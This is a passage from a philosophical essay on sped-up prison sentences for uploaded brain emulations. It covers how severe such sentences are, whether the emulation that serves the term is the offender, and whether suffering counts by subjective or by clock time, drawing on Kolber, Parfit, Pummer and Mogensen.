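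Davies's strongest argument is about a drug that speeds up thought. Nothing outside could keep pace with the prisoner's mind, so the drug would confine prisoners to their own thoughts for as long as it lasted, and he finds it hard to see how this isn't psychological torture. The objection would apply to an emulation only if the state withheld a virtual world running at the emulation's own speed, which would give it plenty to see and do. Against uploaded hard labour, Davies relies on a prediction that the psychological damage would be bad enough to warrant prohibition, even without physical harm.

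Anders Sandberg, Roache's colleague, asked in reply whether "grossly inhumane" means anything more than a breach of current cultural standards. He thought human dignity was too hard to apply consistently. A surgeon can remove a bullet from a suspect under local anaesthetic to obtain evidence without obviously degrading anyone. If that did violate dignity, then decades in prison, which change both body and personality, surely would too. Whether a very long sentence makes life not worth living is a factual question, and the answer varies from person to person. Sandberg thought people generally adapt better than we expect and are good at finding hope in small things.

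Davies accepted that the facts might prove him wrong, in which case he would happily revise his view. But he argued that a general principle against inhumane treatment can depend on social facts for its details. His example was keeping people alive for several normal lifespans just to imprison them, which is inhumane now but might become permissible once everybody lives that long. The reply agreed and gave the similar example of banning a parolee from the internet, which may have made sense in the 1980s and 1990s but is now too great a restriction.

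By this reasoning, a thousand-year sentence might be fairly ordinary in a society of fast emulations who had each lived for thousands of subjective years, but it would still be more than ten lifetimes for a biological person uploaded in the morning and returned in the evening.

In *Retribution and the Experience of Punishment*, Bronsteen, Buccafusco and Masur (2010) argue that people adjust quickly to imprisonment, so the bad experience comes disproportionately at the start. If they are right, long sentences are less cruel than Davies fears, but they are also an inefficient way to punish, since the nine-hundredth year might add very little to the punishment. Sandberg considered rehabilitation and incapacitation far more plausible reasons for punishing people than retribution, and pointed out that neither benefits from added suffering.

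### Measuring severity

To decide whether a sped-up sentence fits a crime, a court would need to measure the sentence's severity. Commenting on Roache's post, Sandberg observed that courts can't do this with any precision, because how bad prison is depends on the prisoner's state of mind and on later events. The law's margin of error is already enormous if it allows a 1,000-year sentence for a prisoner who will die after serving 30 years.

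Kolber argues that what the prisoner experiences must be part of the measure. He imagines two offenders, Sensitive and Insensitive, who commit the same crime and spend four years in identical prisons. Sensitive lives in constant fear and distress, while Insensitive finds prison merely difficult and unpleasant. Kolber concludes that Sensitive receives the harsher punishment. (He doesn't conclude that Sensitive should get a shorter term, since there may be good policy reasons for giving them both the same one.)

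His main argument is that anyone who knowingly causes serious distress needs a justification for it. Suppose a sadistic warden adds something to the water that makes the prisoners more anxious. Their cells and sentences stay the same, so if experience didn't count, nobody would have grounds to object.

The rival view measures punishment by the liberty it takes away. On this view, Sensitive and Insensitive lose the same freedoms for the same four years, so their punishments are equal. Kolber replies with the case of a man sentenced to a week of home confinement without being told. He happens to stay in all week and never finds out about the guard at the door. He was not free to leave, but most people would agree that he hasn't had a retributive punishment. Kolber also argues that nobody can rank losses of liberty without asking how people experience them. The floor area of a cell, for example,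 matters largely because people like having room to move.

Simons (2009), in *Retributivists Need Not and Should Not Endorse the Subjectivist Account of Punishment*, accepts that experience is sometimes relevant but denies that it is decisive. Prison takes away freedom of movement, job prospects and normal family life, and Simons thinks these objective losses also matter a great deal. Such losses also explain why a retributivist can regard death as the most severe punishment even for someone who isn't afraid of it.

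Simons gives an example close to a sped-up sentence, in which a machine takes five minutes to give an offender the illusion of having spent ten years in prison without seeing family or friends. He believes most people would say the offender had not been adequately punished. The philosopher Robert Nozick had earlier imagined a machine that gives people the illusion of a successful life, and argued that we wouldn't want to plug in because we value real achievements and relationships. Simons thinks real losses matter in punishment in the same way.

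Simons's example is an imperfect comparison with uploading because his offender has only the illusion of ten years, whereas an emulation would live through all of them. I suspect the word "illusion" accounts for some of the reaction to his example. But the offender in the machine also loses no liberty or opportunities in the outside world, and a sped-up sentence has the same defect.

Other objections to Kolber matter less here. Markel and Flanders (2010), in *Bentham on Stilts*, deny that differences in how people experience punishment are critically relevant to the institutions that punish them. Simons adds that the state isn't responsible for every unusual sensitivity. Both points concern differences between prisoners serving the same sentence. With a sped-up sentence, the state chooses the speed factor, and everyone who runs at that factor for a day gets the same subjective time. A judge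 could refuse to give claustrophobic offenders shorter terms and still accept that running a mind a million times faster makes a day in a cell a much heavier penalty.

The state also couldn't describe the extra centuries as a side effect. Kolber, in *Unintentional Punishment*, answers scholars who say that the state need not take account of bad experiences it didn't intend. Their view wouldn't apply to a sped-up sentence, because the long experience is its whole purpose.

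### A thousand years inside, one day outside

Suppose a court is sentencing a 27-year-old murderer, and that the offender would return to the same body after a sped-up sentence. The two sentences would compare like this:

| | Ordinary 30-year sentence | 1,000-year sentence at a factor of one million |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective time in confinement | 30 years | 1,000 years |
| Absence from the lives of family and friends | 30 years | 8.8 hours |
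| Ageing of the body | 30 years | 8.8 hours |
| Age at release | 57 | 27 |

On Kolber's account, the sped-up sentence is much harsher, unless the prisoner adapts so well that the centuries stop being unpleasant. If severity is measured by calendar time without liberty, the sped-up sentence is lighter than a weekend in jail. That is hard to believe when the prisoner experiences a thousand years of being unable to leave or see their children. Defenders of the liberty view could avoid this problem by counting subjective time instead. They would not have to accept the rest of Kolber's theory, because subjective time measures how much life the prisoner experiences rather than how distressing it is.

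In a sped-up sentence, a prisoner could experience a thousand years apart from a spouse who waits less than a day. This would spare the family much of the hardship of an ordinary sentence, although they might get back someone they hardly recognised. The offender would also keep their youth and most of their future. So a sped-up sentence, however long, would not satisfy a retributivist who thinks that murderers should forfeit much of their normal life among other people.

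Pausing an emulation would do the opposite. If the state stopped the program for thirty years, the offender would experience no confinement but would wake up to find their parents dead and their children grown. This would be no punishment if only the offender's experience during those years counted, and as bad as thirty years in a cell if only calendar time did. It seems to me a serious penalty but a lighter one than the cell, which suggests that both experience and outside losses count. Kolber and Simons could each accept this, since Kolber allows that punishment may consist of more than bad experiences.

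A sped-up sentence can therefore be very severe, but in a different way from ordinary imprisonment. Simons believes modern prison sentences are mainly meant to deprive people of good things rather than to inflict pain. A sped-up sentence leaves the prisoner most of the outside life that prison normally takes away, so the experience of confinement has to supply nearly all the punishment. This makes it more like a long flogging than a prison term, and so more vulnerable to Wallace's objection. Gray (2010), in *Punishment as Suffering*, says that subjectivist critics portray criminal punishment as "a grand machine" for producing suffering, which is a fairly accurate description of a computer running a sped-up sentence.

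Speed would also remove a practical limit on adjusting sentences to the individual. Roache asks whether states should use technology to make a punishment feel similar to everyone who receives it. Simons warns that even a life sentence might cause a hardened criminal less suffering than a very sensitive person endures in a few weeks. A court trying to equalise their suffering in an ordinary prison could extend the hardened criminal's sentence only until death, whereas it could keep adding centuries to the sentence of a sped-up emulation.

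### Using speed to spare the offender decades

The same technology could make punishment kinder. In the part of the Aeon interview that Gizmodo republished, Roache asked whether it is acceptable to lock people up for the best part of the only life they will ever have, or whether it might be more humane to "tinker with their brains and set them free". An emulation could serve thirty subjective years in 16 minutes. Thiriot mentions a ten-year sentence that a person experiences in two years, which for an emulation would require a speed factor of only five. The offender would still experience all ten years but would be released eight years sooner.

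Those years could be worth a lot. Shaw (2022), in *Neuroscience, Criminal Sentencing, and Human Rights*, cites a study of 24 high-income countries in which the suicide rate of male prisoners was three times that of men in general, and the rate of female prisoners was nine times that of women in general. Separation from family and friends is one factor that can contribute. Shaw, who writes about brain treatments that aim to reduce reoffending, argues that psychological damage from prison is almost as objectionable when the state only foresees it as when the state intends it. She also argues that states should offer prisoners a choice between prison and rehabilitative treatment where possible. One could defend a choice between slow and fast imprisonment in a similar way, if the state took equal responsibility for any damage the fast version did.

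Whether a sped-up sentence is merciful depends on what is worst about prison. If the worst part is missing the rest of one's life, a sped-up sentence spares the offender nearly all of that loss. If it is the confinement itself, thirty subjective years feel just as long at any speed. A judge who thought that half the punishment lay in the missed years outside might also double the subjective term to make up for them. To be reliably merciful, a reform would have to limit the subjective term as well as the clock time.

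An offender who chose the fast sentence would also find it hard to back out. At a factor of one million, the first ten years would pass in just over five minutes, before anyone outside could read and consider a request to stop. The software would have to be able to grant the request automatically.

Victims might object to any version. Thiriot thinks they would find it hard to know that the offender was already free to enjoy the rest of life, and the contributor to Eastwest doubts that society would be satisfied either. Simons explains that public reaction could matter even in theory, because some retributivists hold that punishment expresses the community's resentment and so must seem proportionate to the public. Kolber answers that the state shouldn't build public mistakes about suffering into its policy. The public might well be making such a mistake if it dismissed thirty years of confinement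 because they passed in 16 minutes. The state would still have to deal with the reaction, though. Roache worries that people might turn to vigilante violence if the state didn't satisfy their desire for retribution, and they could easily find an offender who had been released the same day.

Research on ordinary sentences is a little more encouraging. The Sentencing Council review reports that the public wants sentences to condemn the wrong and hold the offender to account, and that victims care a great deal about being heard and treated with respect. A less severe sentence that achieves this may be better received than a more severe one that seems perfunctory. A court that explained the sentence and listened to the victim might therefore win some acceptance for a sped-up one, although a sentence lasting 16 minutes would probably still look very perfunctory. Roache also suggests that victims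 or their relatives could have some say in the choice of punishment.

An explanation would not give the victim more time, however. By the evening after the sentencing, the offender would have had thirty years to come to terms with the crime, and the victim only a day. If they lived on the same street, electronic tags and curfews, which Roache also discussed with Aeon, could keep them apart. But these would have to last for years of clock time, which would take away some of the freedom that the fast sentence had saved the offender.

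## Whether the emulation that serves the sentence is the offender

Retributivists want the person who committed the crime to suffer for it, and a sped-up sentence does not achieve this if someone else serves it. Roache wrote in her original post that before using uploading as a punishment, we would need to be sure that scanning an offender's brain and running the result would move the offender onto a computer. The process might instead kill the offender, if the scan destroys the brain, or only copy the brain's activity.

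Suppose the offender is a murderer. If scanning moves the murderer into the emulation, the murderer serves the thousand years and deserves them as much as anyone could. If scanning kills the murderer, the state has carried out an execution, which Roache opposes, and then imprisons a new person who has never hurt anyone. If scanning only makes a copy, the murderer goes unpunished and a new person again serves the sentence. The new person doesn't deserve the sentence in the last two cases, at least if people can deserve punishment only for what they did themselves.

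The emulation couldn't help the court decide which of these had happened, because in all three cases it would remember the murder, recognise the victim's photograph and probably plead guilty. A rough calculation supports Roache's doubt that anyone could settle the matter well enough for sentencing. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that ratio lets a court punish the emulation only if the court is at least 91% sure that the emulation is the murderer, and philosophers are far from that level of agreement.

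Ordinary courts rarely face this problem, because a defendant's body, memories and character usually stay together. In *Limiting Identity in Criminal Law*, Diamantis (2019) writes that criminal law depends on an "identity principle", which holds that responsibility follows identity, but that the law has no coherent view of what identity is. He found no court case that cited Derek Parfit, the best-known modern philosopher on the subject.

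### What the theories of identity imply

Khoury and Matheson describe the two leading approaches to personal identity in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*. On one of them, the biological account, a person is an organism and lasts as long as its vital functions continue. An emulation has no vital functions, so on this account even an exact emulation could never be the murderer.

On the psychological account, a person is a mind. Memories link people to their past experiences, and lasting beliefs, desires and intentions link them to their earlier states of mind. If at least half the usual number of these direct links hold from each day to the next, the same person exists throughout, provided that the chain of links doesn't branch. An emulation made by a destructive scan would then be the murderer, as long as links made by a scanner count. *Personal Identity and Uploading* (Walker, 2011) argues that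 uploading raises no harder problems of identity than the transfers between bodies that philosophers have long discussed.

The ban on branching causes a problem if the murderer survives the scan. The survivor and the emulation both remember the murder, but they are two people, so they can't both be the murderer. Read strictly, the psychological account implies that neither is, which would let anyone escape punishment by getting copied.

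Other philosophers hold that identity is a fact, such as having the same soul, beyond any physical or psychological links. On this view, nobody could find out whether the soul had followed the scan into the computer.

Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that personal identity involves no further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity, and that psychological links matter, whatever causes them, rather than identity. On this view, a murderer facing a destructive scan should dread the emulation's thousand years about as much as a thousand years of ordinary survival in a cell, whether or not we call the emulation the same person.

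| | The scan destroys the brain | The offender survives the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Biological account | The emulation is someone new | The emulation is someone new |
| Psychological account | The emulation is the offender | Strictly, neither is the offender |
| Further fact | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell |
| Parfit | The emulation has what matters | Both have what matters |

Parfit was more cautious about desert. He thought one could defend the view that desert requires the further fact, and that nobody deserves punishment because there is no such fact. He thought one could also defend the view that psychological continuity is enough. In *D. Parfito reduktyvizmo iššūkiai baudžiamosios teisės teorijoms*, Šataitis (2025) writes that Parfit later decided that nobody can deserve to suffer, but finds Parfit's reasons inconsistent.

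A slower procedure probably wouldn't settle whether the emulation is the offender. Many people feel they would survive the gradual replacement of neurons described earlier, but not a scan that copied the whole brain at once. Conscious Entities' *Mind uploading does speed matter* (2015) reports Keith Wiley and Randal Koene's argument that the pace makes no difference. It's hard to see why surgeons should have to wait a day between neurons, and if they don't, they might as well replace them all at once.

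In *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, the philosopher Theron Pummer (2014) offers a partial answer to this problem. He imagines a repentant killer whose brain splits in a road accident. Surgeons put each half into a new body, and two people wake up, each with the killer's memories and character. If only one half had survived, that person would have been the killer. Two people can't both be identical to one, but Pummer finds it implausible that either should escape punishment for that reason. He calls each of them a "continuer" of the killer, and argues that if wrongdoers deserve punishment, their continuers may too.

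This closes the loophole for murderers who get themselves copied, but it doesn't remove Roache's doubt, because a court would still have to decide whether a person can become a program. An emulation is a continuer only if it would have been the murderer if it had been the only survivor, and defenders of the biological account deny that it would have been.

### When the original goes free

Suppose the state scans the murderer harmlessly, makes the copy serve the sentence, and releases the original. The police punish a suspect's copy in the television drama "White Christmas". If the copy isn't a continuer of the murderer, the state has punished an innocent person and left the murderer unpunished.

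If the copy is a continuer, the original would still deserve the full term after the copy had served one. Pummer argues that the mere existence of another person can't change how much somebody deserves. Luck can affect how much punishment people get, he writes, but Satan wouldn't deserve any less if he found a bunker where nobody could punish him.

The original might not suffer much, either. On Pummer's view, the murderer has every reason before the scan to fear what will happen to the copy, but afterwards the two should care about each other at most as siblings or close friends do. A murderer who wakes up after the scan and learns that the copy is serving the sentence could reasonably feel relieved.

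Punishing only the original would be no better, as members of a mailing list noticed. Schrader (1997), in *Re: Uploading (Who is Who?)*, quotes another member's prediction that criminals would rush to use duplication chambers so that at least one version of them escaped. In the same thread, Sandberg (1997) recalled a comic story about an amoeba-like alien that had sold pornographic pictures to biologists, who used them to illustrate cell division. The alien escaped punishment by dividing, after which both halves claimed to be innocent and pointed out that they were underage.

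### When several copies serve the term

Conscious Entities (2015) imagines moving a guilty robot's program into a new body and loading an innocent program into the old one. The program seems to carry the guilt, since nobody would punish the old body. But engineers could load the guilty program into any number of bodies, and the post asks whether all of them would deserve punishment for what only one robot did.

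Pummer considers a killer who deserves twenty years and then divides into two people. If desert requires identity, neither person deserves anything, which he rejects for the reason given above. If they share the sentence, each deserves ten years, but then one gets a lighter sentence only because the other happened to survive. The remaining answer is that each deserves twenty years, or forty in total. After ten rounds of division, 1,024 people would together deserve 20,480 years for one murder.

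Uploading would make both of the last two answers worse. If a state held that every copy deserved the full term, it could increase the total punishment deserved by making more copies, up to the limit of its computers. If it instead divided the term among the copies, it could run a thousand of them for a year each and declare a 1,000-year sentence complete, even though no copy had served more than a year.

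Pummer thinks people could perhaps accept that division multiplies desert, but that fusion makes this less plausible. Suppose Angela deserves twenty years for a planned murder, Barbara deserves fifteen for an unplanned one, and they fuse into one person. A fair sentence for that person would presumably be between fifteen and twenty years. Now suppose Angela first splits into a million copies, which all fuse with Barbara seconds later. If each copy deserves twenty years, Barbara's fifteen hardly count, and the fused person should get almost twenty. Yet it's hard to believe that splitting for a few seconds could lengthen the sentence.

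One could reply that copies don't deserve the full term if they are about to merge. Pummer answers with a case very like a sped-up sentence, in which the state could fit twenty years of punishment into the seconds before the copies merge. If the reply were right, the state would have to punish copies that were going to stay separate and spare identical ones that were going to merge. Pummer concludes that these cases give some reason to rethink desert, though he isn't sure we should give it up.

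In *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, Walker (2020) instead uses cases of punishment to argue that an acceptable theory of identity must let one person become several. He compares a person to a word, which is a single type however many times it is printed, and the person's copies to the printed tokens. This would make every copy guilty, but it leaves open how long each should serve. Parfit points out that a type is an abstract thing, like a number, and can't love anyone. It presumably can't suffer either, so a particular copy has to serve each year of the sentence.

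### Year 900

Even if the emulation starts out as the offender, it may not remain the offender in the sense that matters for desert. Parfit argues that a convict deserves less punishment as his psychological links to the person who committed the crime weaken, and may deserve none if they are very weak. His example is a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses, at ninety, to having injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. Parfit compares the convict's later self to an accomplice, and uses the comparison to answer the objection that the crime was just as much the convict's own. He replies that every accomplice is just as much an accomplice, but some are more deeply complicit than others.

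He also describes imaginary people who live forever and change as we do, so that direct links last only for a limited period, such as 500 years. A prisoner sped up a million times would live through 500 years in less than four and a half hours. If the prisoner changed at the same rate as these imaginary people, the second half of a 1,000-year sentence would fall on somebody with no distinctive link to the murderer, so the punishment in year 900, for example, would be wholly undeserved.

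Khoury and Matheson reach this verdict about a similar case. At the age of 30, Leon, a ruthless conquistador, massacres the people of an island and then drinks from a well that prolongs his life. By the age of 530, he has the character of a moral saint and no memory of the massacre. Khoury and Matheson argue that he is no longer blameworthy, because nothing in his mind that led to the massacre remains, although he may still owe his victims compensation.

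Some evidence suggests that ordinary people think roughly this way. In *Statutes of limitations and personal identity*, Mott told 275 people about a drunk driver whom the police identified between a day and thirty years after the offence. The longer the delay, the less they agreed that punishing him was right, partly because they saw less connection between the man and his earlier self. But their answers depended much more on whether they thought he had earned the right to stop worrying about arrest, and a prisoner who has been in a cell the whole time has no such claim.

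Drawing on the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, Šataitis identifies a weakness in the comparison with an accomplice. An accomplice chooses to help, but a later self comes into existence only after the crime, so it made no such choice. Sebo (2015), in *Time slice agency and moral responsibility*, argues that people can be complicit in or liable for what an earlier agent did even if they are not that agent. Šataitis suggests that a later self controls some of the consequences, because it can give up the profits of the crime or repair the harm. But a prisoner in a virtual cell, running too fast to talk to the victims, could do very little of either.

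The main reply to Khoury and Matheson is Randolph Clarke's *Still Guilty*, which holds that blameworthiness never fades. Leon's flaw is that he committed mass murder, and he still has that flaw at 530, however saintly he has become. If blame required the bad attitudes to survive, nobody could rightly blame Hitler now, since the dead have no attitudes. This is a strong reply about blame, but it doesn't justify year 900 of the sentence, because Clarke says explicitly that a wrongdoer can remain blameworthy without deserving further punishment.

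To defend punishing the prisoner in year 900 of the sentence, a retributivist has to say that desert lasts until the offender has suffered enough. Practical Ethics mentions this view in discussing the prosecution of decades-old crimes. Fazeli argues in a dissertation that even blameworthiness can end once wrongdoers have received the harm they deserve. On such views, it doesn't matter how much the prisoner has changed, and year 900 is deserved only if the first 899 weren't enough.

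Someone who accepts Parfit's argument might try to justify the sentence by keeping the prisoner's mind from changing. John Locke thought that punishing people for what they can't remember is no different from creating them miserable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains, but Parfit thinks changes of character matter more, so preserving memory alone wouldn't be enough. Restoring lost memories wouldn't help either if Pummer is right that an innocent person given false memories of a murder doesn't deserve punishment, because those memories have the wrong kind of cause. The operators would have to preserve the murderer's character for a thousand years, which would prevent any reform. Roache's plan, by contrast, leaves rehabilitation until after the hard labour, when there might be little of the original offender left to rehabilitate.

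### Returning to a body

Roache's plan allows for a return to a biological body, but the scanning method described earlier slices up the original brain, so there would be none to return to. Engineers would have to build a new one and set its connections to match the emulation's final state, which is much harder than reading them. On the biological account, whoever woke up would be another new person, not the offender.

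A thousand years of memories might fit into a human brain. If the emulation kept the size and structure of a human brain throughout, whatever it still remembered at the end would fit, though it would probably have forgotten most of the sentence. If the engineers had given it extra memory to stop it forgetting, the memories of some centuries would have to be left out.

If the scan were harmless, the murderer's body could sleep through the day, and the engineers could then try to add the emulation's memories to the sleeping brain. This would fuse two people who had been apart for a thousand subjective years. Parfit supposes that when people fuse, their compatible traits survive and their conflicting ones weaken or cancel out, so fusing a murderer with a reformed prisoner might produce somebody half reformed. It would also be hard to work out how much punishment the fused person deserves. On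 Pummer's reasoning, the sleeper still deserves the full thousand years and the emulation deserves no more. One of the rules he considers would average the two and give the fused person 500 more years.

If the engineers wrote nothing back, the murderer would fall asleep in the morning and wake up in the evening with no memory of prison. This reverses the machine Simons imagined, which gave an offender the illusion of ten years that nobody had lived through. Here somebody would have lived through a thousand years that the murderer does not remember. The murderer would have suffered some fear beforehand and lost a day, and would be no more reformed. Unless the state kept the emulation running, it would have to delete the one who had served the sentence and might by then be as harmless as Leon.

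## Thought experiments on whether faster suffering is a greater wrong

If emulations can feel, whoever serves a sped-up sentence will suffer, whether they are the offender or an innocent copy. How much they suffer depends partly on the right way to measure a pain's length. On the subjective-time view, how bad a pain is depends on how long it lasts in the sufferer's subjective time, while on the clock-time view it depends on how long the pain lasts by the clock.

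Three cases bring out the disagreement. In each, an emulation is in steady pain of the same intensity.

- Case A: The emulation runs at ordinary speed and is in pain for a year.
- Case B: The computer runs the same year of pain at a speed factor of 1,000, so it is over in 8.8 hours.
- Case C: The computer keeps up the factor of 1,000, and the pain, for a whole year by the clock.

| | Subjective time | Clock time | Badness on the subjective-time view | Badness on the clock-time view |
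|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 year | 1 year | 1 | 1 |
| Case B | 1 year | 8.8 hours | 1 | 0.001 |
| Case C | 1,000 years | 1 year | 1,000 | 1 |

"Speeding up suffering" can mean going from A to B or from A to C, and people often confuse the two. Comparing A with B tests whether a given stretch of suffering is less bad when it is over sooner. A court faces this question if it has fixed a sentence of 1,000 subjective years and is now choosing the speed. Comparing A with C tests whether a clock year is worse when more suffering fits into it. A court faces this question if it has fixed a sentence of four clock years, as does a torturer who can use the computer only until morning.

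The two answers depend on each other. Case C could consist of case B repeated a thousand times in a row, and both views count that as a thousand times as bad as B. Anyone who thinks B is as bad as A must therefore think C is a thousand times as bad as A, so the dispute comes down to how B compares with A. Someone who says that B is as bad as A because it feels the same, but that C is no worse than A because both last a year, has to deny that repeated pains add up.

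### The case for subjective time

Bostrom and Yudkowsky limit their principle to cases where the length of an experience matters in its own right. In those cases, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". The principle covers pain but not, for example, how long a prisoner's children go without a parent. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also explain that familiar moral rules such as "Longer pains are worse" are for creatures whose subjective time hardly varies, and give no guidance when subjective and objective duration differ.

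One question is whether a fast AI in pain has a more urgent claim to relief than a human in pain. If the AI runs 1,000 times faster than a human, it experiences almost 17 hours of pain during a one-minute delay. The subjective-time view implies that a rescuer should help the AI first unless the human's pain is far more intense, while the clock-time view implies that the AI's speed is no reason to prefer either.

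In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) treat conscious experience as a quantity that can increase because more individuals have it, one individual has it repeatedly, or it lasts longer in subjective time. They propose that running a program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once, and that running it in half the time changes neither the quantity nor the quality of the experience. Together, these claims imply the subjective-time column of the table. But Bostrom and Shulman put their propositions forward "very tentatively" and don't argue for the ones above.

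In *Sentience and clock speed*, an online discussion started by Tomasik (2011), Pablo Stafforini suggested that people who count only pleasure and pain should care about which computation takes place. On this view, a faster computer running the same program produces the same amount of pain in less time. Tomasik agreed that if an algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, running those steps matters equally at any speed.

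Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) argues instead from how experiences feel. If what it is like to have one experience is exactly the same as what it is like to have another, the post claims, they have the same intrinsic value. Cases A and B feel the same, so they must be equally bad. (The post's own examples concern pains that seem equally long although one lasts five minutes and the other ten. The principle fits an emulation better, because its whole mind runs faster.)

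The same post explains why the clock-time view is attractive. Ten minutes of pain contains ten one-minute pains, five minutes contains only five, and more pain is worse than less. Vacchablogga replies that more pain is worse only if all else is equal, which it isn't when the speeds differ. That is fair, but it doesn't settle whether to count minutes or steps. An unfinished reply to Mogensen, *draft amnesty week response to mogenson on subjective time*, concedes that adding up a pain's moments gives the clock-time view an obvious rationale, and that the subjective-time view can't be justified in the same way.

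Shulman and Bostrom use subjective time to argue that digital minds could become "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being than humans can from the same resources. If a digital mind fits thousands of subjective years into a calendar year, they write, subjective time seems to be the right measure of how much it gains from a longer life. A rich emulation could then buy itself centuries of extra life by renting faster hardware. For support they cite the principle that Bostrom and Yudkowsky state without argument, so this part of their case rests on intuition.

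### One life at several speeds

Mogensen rejects the subjective-time view, but he sets out the thought experiment that he thinks makes it persuasive to many people. Doctors scatter tiny probes through the nervous system of a newborn called Simone. The probes record all her neural activity, down to the molecules, until she dies. Engineers then use the recordings to build a digital simulation of her life and run it several times at different speeds. Some runs finish in under an hour and others take decades. (To fit an 80-year life into an hour, the speed factor would have to be about 700,000.)

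If a suitable program can be conscious, each run creates a new person who goes through everything that Simone went through. Each run simulates the same neural processing with the same computations, and each life feels the same from the inside. Many people find it natural to conclude that all these lives go equally well, at least as far as feelings are concerned. But their pains and pleasures take up vastly different amounts of clock time, so clock time can't be the right measure. Measuring by subjective time would explain why the lives are equal.

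It matters that the computer recomputes Simone's life on each run. The forum post *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* describes a thought experiment in which technicians simulate ten seconds of a man's torture, save every state of the simulated brain to disk, and then load the states back into memory in order. Next they encrypt the saved states and lose the key. Finally they use a key so long that the result can't be told apart from random numbers. Writing random numbers to memory can't hurt anyone, but it is hard to say at which step the torture stops.

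Several commenters thought the man suffered when the computer worked out the states, and that copying those states during playback adds no suffering. If they are right, a torturer couldn't multiply a victim's suffering just by playing a recording back at high speed.

### Mogensen's rebuttal

In a paper published in the philosophy journal *Noûs* in November 2025, Mogensen accepts for the sake of argument that if Simone and her copies fare equally well, subjective time is a plausible explanation. But he denies there is good reason to think they do.

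One possible reason is that the lives are subjectively indistinguishable, and that experiences nobody could tell apart from the inside must be equally good or bad. Mogensen asks what "indistinguishable" means for an experience that takes time. Feeling the same at the end isn't enough. Someone who has been in pain for one minute, with false memories of five more, feels the same as someone in the sixth minute of real pain, but has suffered less. The experiences have to be compared moment by moment, which requires deciding which moment of one to match with which moment of the other.

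Suppose one Simone runs at ordinary speed and another runs 1,000 times faster. If we match moments by the clock, then ten days after the start we are comparing a newborn with a woman of 27, and their experiences are nothing alike. If we match moments by stage of life, we compare one first day at school with another and find no difference. Both methods beg the question, because each assumes that its own measure of time, clock or subjective, is the right one for lining up the two lives.

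A neutral test would require only that there is some way of matching the moments one to one so that the subject can't tell any matched pair apart. Mogensen answers this with a very simple mind that feels a pain of constant intensity and remembers nothing beyond the last few milliseconds. In one version, the mind comes into existence, is in pain for exactly one second and vanishes. In the other, the pain lasts for two seconds. The following rule matches each time *t* in the short pain with a time in the long one:

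*f*(*t*) = 2*t*

Each moment of either pain is paired with exactly one moment of the other. For example, the moment at 0.3 seconds in the shorter pain is paired with the moment at 0.6 seconds in the longer one. Paired moments feel the same, so the two pains pass the neutral test. Yet the longer pain is surely worse, because it feels the same and lasts twice as long. Two experiences can therefore be indistinguishable in this sense without being equally bad.

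This defeats the argument from indistinguishability. It also defeats Vacchablogga's principle, unless "exactly the same" already includes sameness of length. It doesn't defeat the subjective-time view, because if the simple mind runs at the same speed both times, the two-second pain also contains twice as much subjective time and is twice as bad on both views. In the 2023 working version of his paper, Mogensen defends the idea of subjective duration against a similar example. He writes that a mind that forgets everything within a second can't tell one minute of pain from two, but the subjective length of the pain can still add up from its parts. The two views would disagree only if the short pain were the long one run at double speed, and then it is no longer obvious that the long one is worse.

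The other reason to think the lives are equally good is that every run carries out the same computation. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, passes through a series of configurations according to fixed rules. The model specifies the order of the configurations but not how long each one lasts. If a mind is a computation of this kind, the argument goes, the time the computation takes can't affect the mind.

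Mogensen thinks this reads too much into a well-known limitation of the model. Critics of computational theories of mind have long complained that thinking happens in real time and Turing machines leave time out. Defenders reply that psychologists can add assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation. They thereby concede that the model alone is incomplete, and what a model leaves out is poor evidence about the thing it represents.

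*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of objections to machine consciousness, reports a stronger claim by O'Ritchie and Klein that in real-time computing, correct timing has to be part of the task. For example, a program that inflates an airbag a minute late has not done its job. The survey takes this as a reason to enrich the idea of computation, not to give up on computational theories of mind. The claim gives only limited support to the clock-time view, because an emulation and its virtual world speed up together, so their timing is wrong only by a clock that the emulation never sees.

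Mogensen claims only to shift the burden of proof onto people who think that subjective duration matters, and in the working version he says he offers no positive argument for the clock-time view. He also gives some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration is fundamental and that something else explains why longer pains are worse. He spends much of the rest of his paper attacking felt duration, which the subjective-time view doesn't depend on.

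### Two brains, and a mind on pause

A defender of the subjective-time view can argue for it without appealing to computation. In this thought experiment, two identical brains go through the same physical events, but one takes half as long. Its signals travel twice as fast, and the gaps between its neurons' firings are half as long. The defender claims that any plausible theory of consciousness should count the pain in both brains as equally bad.

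Mogensen's point about models also applies here. Calling the two sets of events "the same" leaves out how long they take, and experience takes time. The defender can ask what fact about experience this timeless description fails to explain. If the only answer is that experience takes time, the two sides are at a standoff.

The defender still seems to have the stronger argument. Neither brain could ever notice, remember or report a difference in how long its pain lasted. The simple mind with the two-second pain couldn't report its extra second either, but that second involved more brain activity, whereas the slower of the two brains does nothing that the faster one doesn't also do.

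The clock-time view is also hard to apply to minds that run slowly or stop. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who asks about a computer paused for 1,000 years midway through an experience. Does the experience stretch over the gap, or does the subject feel nothing during it? Shiller also asks about a computer that takes one step every thousand years and is idle in between.

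The natural answer is that a paused mind feels nothing, so a pause adds no time in pain. But engineers usually slow a processor by making it wait longer between steps, so a slow emulation may just be one that pauses very often. If none of the pauses count as time in pain, a slow run contains no more of it than a fast one, and case A is no worse than case B. If they do count, an operator could make an hour of toothache as bad as a year of it by running the emulation slowly enough, although the emulation would experience only an hour of it.

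A supporter of the clock-time view could say that pauses don't count but slower signals do. But it would be odd if the badness of a prisoner's pain depended on how engineers slowed the computer. Mogensen allows in a footnote that somebody might deny that slower runs fill more time with experience. He also considers whether human consciousness comes in short bursts separated by gaps, so that a faster mind could fit more bursts into the same clock time. That would make case C somewhat worse than case A even on the clock-time view, but only until the gaps were filled. For C to be a thousand times as bad, humans would have to be conscious for only a thousandth of their waking lives.

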